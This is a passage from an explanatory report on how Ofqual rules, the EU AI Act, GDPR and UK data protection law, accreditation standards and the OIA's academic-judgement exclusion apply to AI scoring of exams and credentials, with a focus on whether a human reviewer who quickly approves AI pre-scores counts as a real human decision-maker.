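The rule covers vocational work too. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* (2023) applies it to all of the awarding body's qualifications, including those that a college or training centre marks itself. It also quotes Ofqual's definition of an assessor as someone who marks, or reviews marking, by using criteria to judge what a learner has achieved. Someone who checks pre-scores can therefore be an assessor only if they judge the work. The reviewer who approves sixty an hour doesn't, so those approvals would almost certainly not satisfy the rule.

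It is much less clear how much more the reviewer would have to do. In Ofqual's January 2026 working paper, Williamson calls the type and degree of human involvement needed for accountability a key regulatory question, and leaves it open. At one extreme, a person re-marks every response, which uses up most of the time the AI was meant to save. At the other, specialists monitor the statistics for each question without reading any scripts, and she asks whether this counts as human review at all. In every case, she wants the awarding organisation to state who is accountable for the final mark and what the person working with the AI is supposed to do.

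The ban on sole marking also restricts routing. For a regulated qualification, an English awarding organisation couldn't leave most scripts unchecked, as New Zealand did in May 2026, however accurate its scorer was. The e-Assessment Association, an industry body, argues in *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* that oversight should be part of adopting AI, not a reason to avoid it. It praises a project in which AI marks agreed with moderated benchmark marks more than 91% of the time and only low-confidence responses went to people. But if nobody marked the other responses, the project's design would break the current English rule.

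A company or charity that issues badges outside Ofqual's system is free to ignore this rule, though not the data protection law described below.

### The EU AI Act: which credentials count as high-risk?

Apart from its bans, the AI Act's strictest rules apply to the uses of AI that it classes as high-risk, which are listed in Annex III. Point 3(b) of the annex, quoted in Media & Learning's *AI in Education* (2026), covers AI whose purpose is to "evaluate learning outcomes". The point also covers cases in which the results help to steer people's learning at institutions that provide education or vocational training.

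The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date for Annex III systems as 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) explains that the delay allows time for technical standards and other support. A scorer already on the market by the new date will generally be exempt until its design changes significantly, which may happen soon if it is built on a language model.

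Whether point 3(b) reaches a professional credential depends on how one reads it. This is a plausible reading, not a settled one:

| Credential | High-risk if AI scores it? |
|---|---|
| Certificate from a college or training provider | Yes |
| Certificate from an outside body at the end of a training course | Very probably |
| Certification open to anyone with experience, with no course | Unclear |
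| Employer's own badge, used to decide promotions | Probably, under the separate category for employment |

The third row is the difficult one. A certification body could argue that point 3 doesn't cover it, because the point is headed "Education and vocational training" and the body tests competence from any source, not the outcomes of learning. But the mention of institutions in point 3(b) can be read as limiting only the part about steering people's learning. The purpose of the category also favours a broad reading. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* explains that these systems may determine the course of a person's working life and their ability to earn a living, which is at least as true of a licence to practise as of a college exam.

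e-Assessment Association's *Credentialing and the EU AI Act*, a sponsored article, treats automated scoring and pass/fail recommendations in credentialing as candidates for the high-risk class. The Commission published draft guidelines on classification (2026) on 19 May, with a section on AI that evaluates learning outcomes. Such guidelines don't bind the courts, so a certification body in the third row would be wise to prepare as if the duties applied.

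Adding a human reviewer does not take an AI scorer out of the high-risk category. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines* reports the Commission's reasoning that human involvement can't change what a system is for. Article 6(3), reproduced in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, bases its exemption on the AI's task. It covers narrow or preparatory tasks that do not materially influence a decision, and the supplier must document why it applies. The Act's example is software that checks afterwards whether a teacher has departed from their usual grading pattern. An AI used only to check human marks might fit that description.

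A supplier might call a pre-score "preparatory" too, because a person decides afterwards, but that would be hard to defend, since the experiments on anchoring suggest that a score seen first influences the result. The exemption also never applies to a system that profiles people, and a regulator could well regard automated scoring of someone's professional competence as profiling.

### What the AI Act asks of reviewers

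Article 14 requires suppliers to build a high-risk scoring system so that the people who oversee it can understand its limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output in any particular case. The system must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the awarding body that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to tell candidates that a high-risk system is helping to decide their result.

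Neither article requires a person to check every score, so the Act is less strict than Ofqual here. The reviewer who handles sixty candidates an hour may be qualified and have a working override button. But the awarding body would have trouble showing that it gave the reviewer enough "support", because a minute per candidate leaves no time to interpret a score, let alone reverse one. A regulator could reasonably find a breach of Article 26 on those facts, though the argument is untested because the duties haven't started yet.

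Suppliers and users of AI already have a separate duty to support their staff's AI literacy. Under the amended wording, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, they must take account of their staff's knowledge and training and of the people on whom they use the AI. For an awarding body, that presumably means teaching reviewers what errors its scorer makes.

The Act's logging rules are of limited use for appeals. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically, and users must keep the logs they control for at least six months. These logs could show when the scorer ran and what it produced, but they need not include the reviewer's reasons. Six months may also be too short if a candidate or employer questions a three-year credential in its second year.

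Article 86 also lets anyone seriously affected by a decision ask the user of a high-risk system for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. If the reviewer checked the score only nominally, the awarding body could offer only the AI's own rationale, which may not describe what produced the score.

### Data protection: who really took the decision?

Data protection law applies because a candidate's answers, and an examiner's comments on them, are personal data. The EU Court of Justice decided this in 2017 in the case of Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland who had asked to see his script from a professional exam. Reviewers should therefore expect candidates to be able to ask for notes about their work.

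Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a credential they need for work would normally have such an effect, but refusing an optional badge might not. An organisation can still fully automate such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, the person must be able to obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

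Under guidance that Europe's data protection authorities finalised in 2018, an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. Someone who routinely applies automated results without any real influence on them does not count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data, which for a credential surely includes the candidate's work. The sixty-an-hour reviewer clearly fails this test. In 2023, an Amsterdam appeal court similarly found that Uber had not shown that its staff played much more than a symbolic part in decisions to close drivers' accounts for suspected fraud.

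A case about credit scores extended Article 22 to the organisation that produces a score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated the probability that a loan applicant would repay, and a lender refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and the lender had made the decision. In December 2023, the Court of Justice held that producing the number is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could be left without protection, because the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't produced and the agency, having made no decision, would have no duty to explain it.

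A pre-score that reviewers nearly always follow looks a lot like SCHUFA's score. One difference is that a scoring company usually processes candidates' work on the awarding body's instructions, so the awarding body remains answerable for the whole process and the gap that worried the court is smaller. But the court's reasoning still makes it hard for an awarding body to rely on a reviewer's signature when the AI's score decides the result in practice.

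Careful reviewers also accept most scores from an accurate AI, so an awarding body can't tell from the acceptance rate alone whether reviewers are exercising judgement. It would need other evidence, such as how often they catch scoring errors planted to test them.

### The UK's looser rule

UK law still has a category of solely automated decisions, but the rules for them have changed. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards. The new rules do not apply to decisions made before 5 February 2026.

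Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in taking it. The sixty-an-hour approvals would almost certainly meet that definition, but this no longer makes them unlawful in most cases. The awarding body can rely on them if it tells candidates about the decision, lets them comment on it and contest it, and provides human intervention when they ask. Stricter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information. The main legal risk is therefore that an awarding body treats these approvals as human decisions and omits the safeguards.

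In England, the same click can therefore be lawful under data protection law and still break Ofqual's rules if the qualification is regulated.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has drafted guidance on what counts as meaningful human involvement. It opened a consultation on 31 March with *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), and Hogan Lovells (2026) expected the final version that summer. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

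In the meantime, legal commentary on hiring offers a practical test. According to Chambers and Partners' *What does the ICO’s warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change the outcome. If the same test applied to credentialing, an audit after candidates receive their results would not turn the original decisions into human ones. A reviewer who may only flag a score for a manager would also fail the test, unless the manager then looks at the work.

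### What accreditors look for

Accreditation standards require a certification body to prove that its process works. ISO/IEC 17024 is the international standard for bodies that certify people. Its 2012 edition doesn't mention AI, but it defines an examiner as a person competent to conduct and score an examination that requires professional judgement, so an AI system can't be an examiner.

The standard also separates scoring from the decision to certify. The certification body must make that decision itself and can't outsource it, and whoever makes it must not have examined or trained the candidate. A reviewer who settles a workplace trainer's criterion scores is acting as an examiner, so someone else must decide on the certificate. If that second person only confirms that the total is above the cut score, the reviewer is the only person who could catch a wrong pre-score. If the reviewer then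 approves pre-scores without checking them, the record will show two responsible people even though neither has judged the work.

Several other requirements would reveal the problem with the sixty-an-hour reviewer. The body must monitor how reliable its examiners' judgements are, which it can't do if they accept automated scores without making judgements of their own. It must gather enough information to support each decision and to trace it on appeal, and people who took no part in the decision must handle the appeal. It must also keep records for at least one full certification cycle, which is often several years, compared with six months under the AI Act. ISO has been revising the 2012 edition, so a certification body should ask its accreditor which text applies.

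The National Commission for Certifying Agencies (NCCA) accredits individual certification programmes, mostly in the United States. Its standards call for documented scoring procedures, trained raters where scoring involves judgement, evidence that pass/fail decisions are reliable, and a published appeals policy. A programme that described its process as human scoring would need evidence about its human scorers, which a list of the AI scores they approved wouldn't provide.

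The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three US professional associations published in 2014, covered automated scoring well before current language models existed. They call for a programme to document how accurate the algorithm is, what responses look like at each score level, and the theory and evidence for using the algorithm. For credentials, they also call for estimates of how consistent the pass/fail decisions are. They don't require a human reviewer, and a nominal human check wouldn't make up for weak evidence. A programme with strong evidence could meet the standards with automated scoring alone.

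More recent guidance refers to AI directly. In 2025, the International Test Commission and the Association of Test Publishers issued guidelines on technology-based assessment, which Williamson summarises. They allow anything from no human review to entirely human marking, provided the choice reflects the quality of each method and the stakes. They also call for defined processes for reviewing the scorer's performance during and after each round of assessment and for handling errors. They recommend that AI scores come from "bias-free methods" that internal and external experts can explain. No scorer, human or automated, is literally free of bias, and Williamson's account of how opaque language models are suggests that their scores will also be difficult to explain.

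### Could AI marking cost universities their protection?

UK universities have a further reason to care who made the judgement behind a mark. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) hears student complaints in England and Wales, but the Higher Education Act 2004 bars it from considering a complaint to the extent that the complaint concerns academic judgement. A student can challenge the procedure used to reach a mark, but not the examiner's opinion that an essay deserved 58.

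Jim Dickinson argues in Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) that AI marking puts at risk the protection of academic judgement from student challenges. The OIA defines academic judgement as one for which an academic expert's opinion is essential. University of Cambridge's *Academic Judgment* similarly ties it to the professional and scholarly expertise of staff. Dickinson infers that a student can't dispute an expert's view but can dispute whether an expert formed one, because who or what decided the mark is a question of fact, which the OIA can investigate.

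In a case the OIA summarised in July 2025, an MBA student claimed that AI had written the feedback on their dissertation. The university denied it, and the OIA found it reasonable to give more weight to the marker's own account than to an AI-detection tool. Dickinson argues that this defence changes once AI is officially part of the process, because the marker can no longer say the mark was entirely their own work.

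He rejects the usual answer, which is to have an academic check the AI's mark and sign it off. He argues that a number already on the page becomes the default, and that the academic saves time only by not redoing the thinking. The second claim may be too strong, since an academic could judge an essay in full and save time only on writing comments, as assessors in the Australian portfolio trial said they did.

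Sarpong argues the opposite in *AI no substitute for human judgement?*, though not as a direct reply. He argues that academics who review and refine AI-drafted critiques will mark more rigorously and consistently than tired people working alone, but he concedes that this might not save much time. If academics do work that way, they form their own view, and the university should keep its protection. A university that adopts AI mainly to cut marking hours cannot rely on his argument.

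Dickinson is predicting how complaints will be decided, and the OIA could decide that a careful review of an AI mark still counts as academic judgement. A university can improve its position by having markers record a provisional mark and their reasons before they see the AI's mark. It could then show that an expert had formed a view independently.

The OIA doesn't cover most professional awarding bodies, so this statutory protection doesn't apply to them. But their own appeal rules often contain a similar exclusion, so candidates can challenge the procedure but not the assessor's professional judgement. A body with such a rule is open to the same objection if its assessors only approve what the AI proposes.
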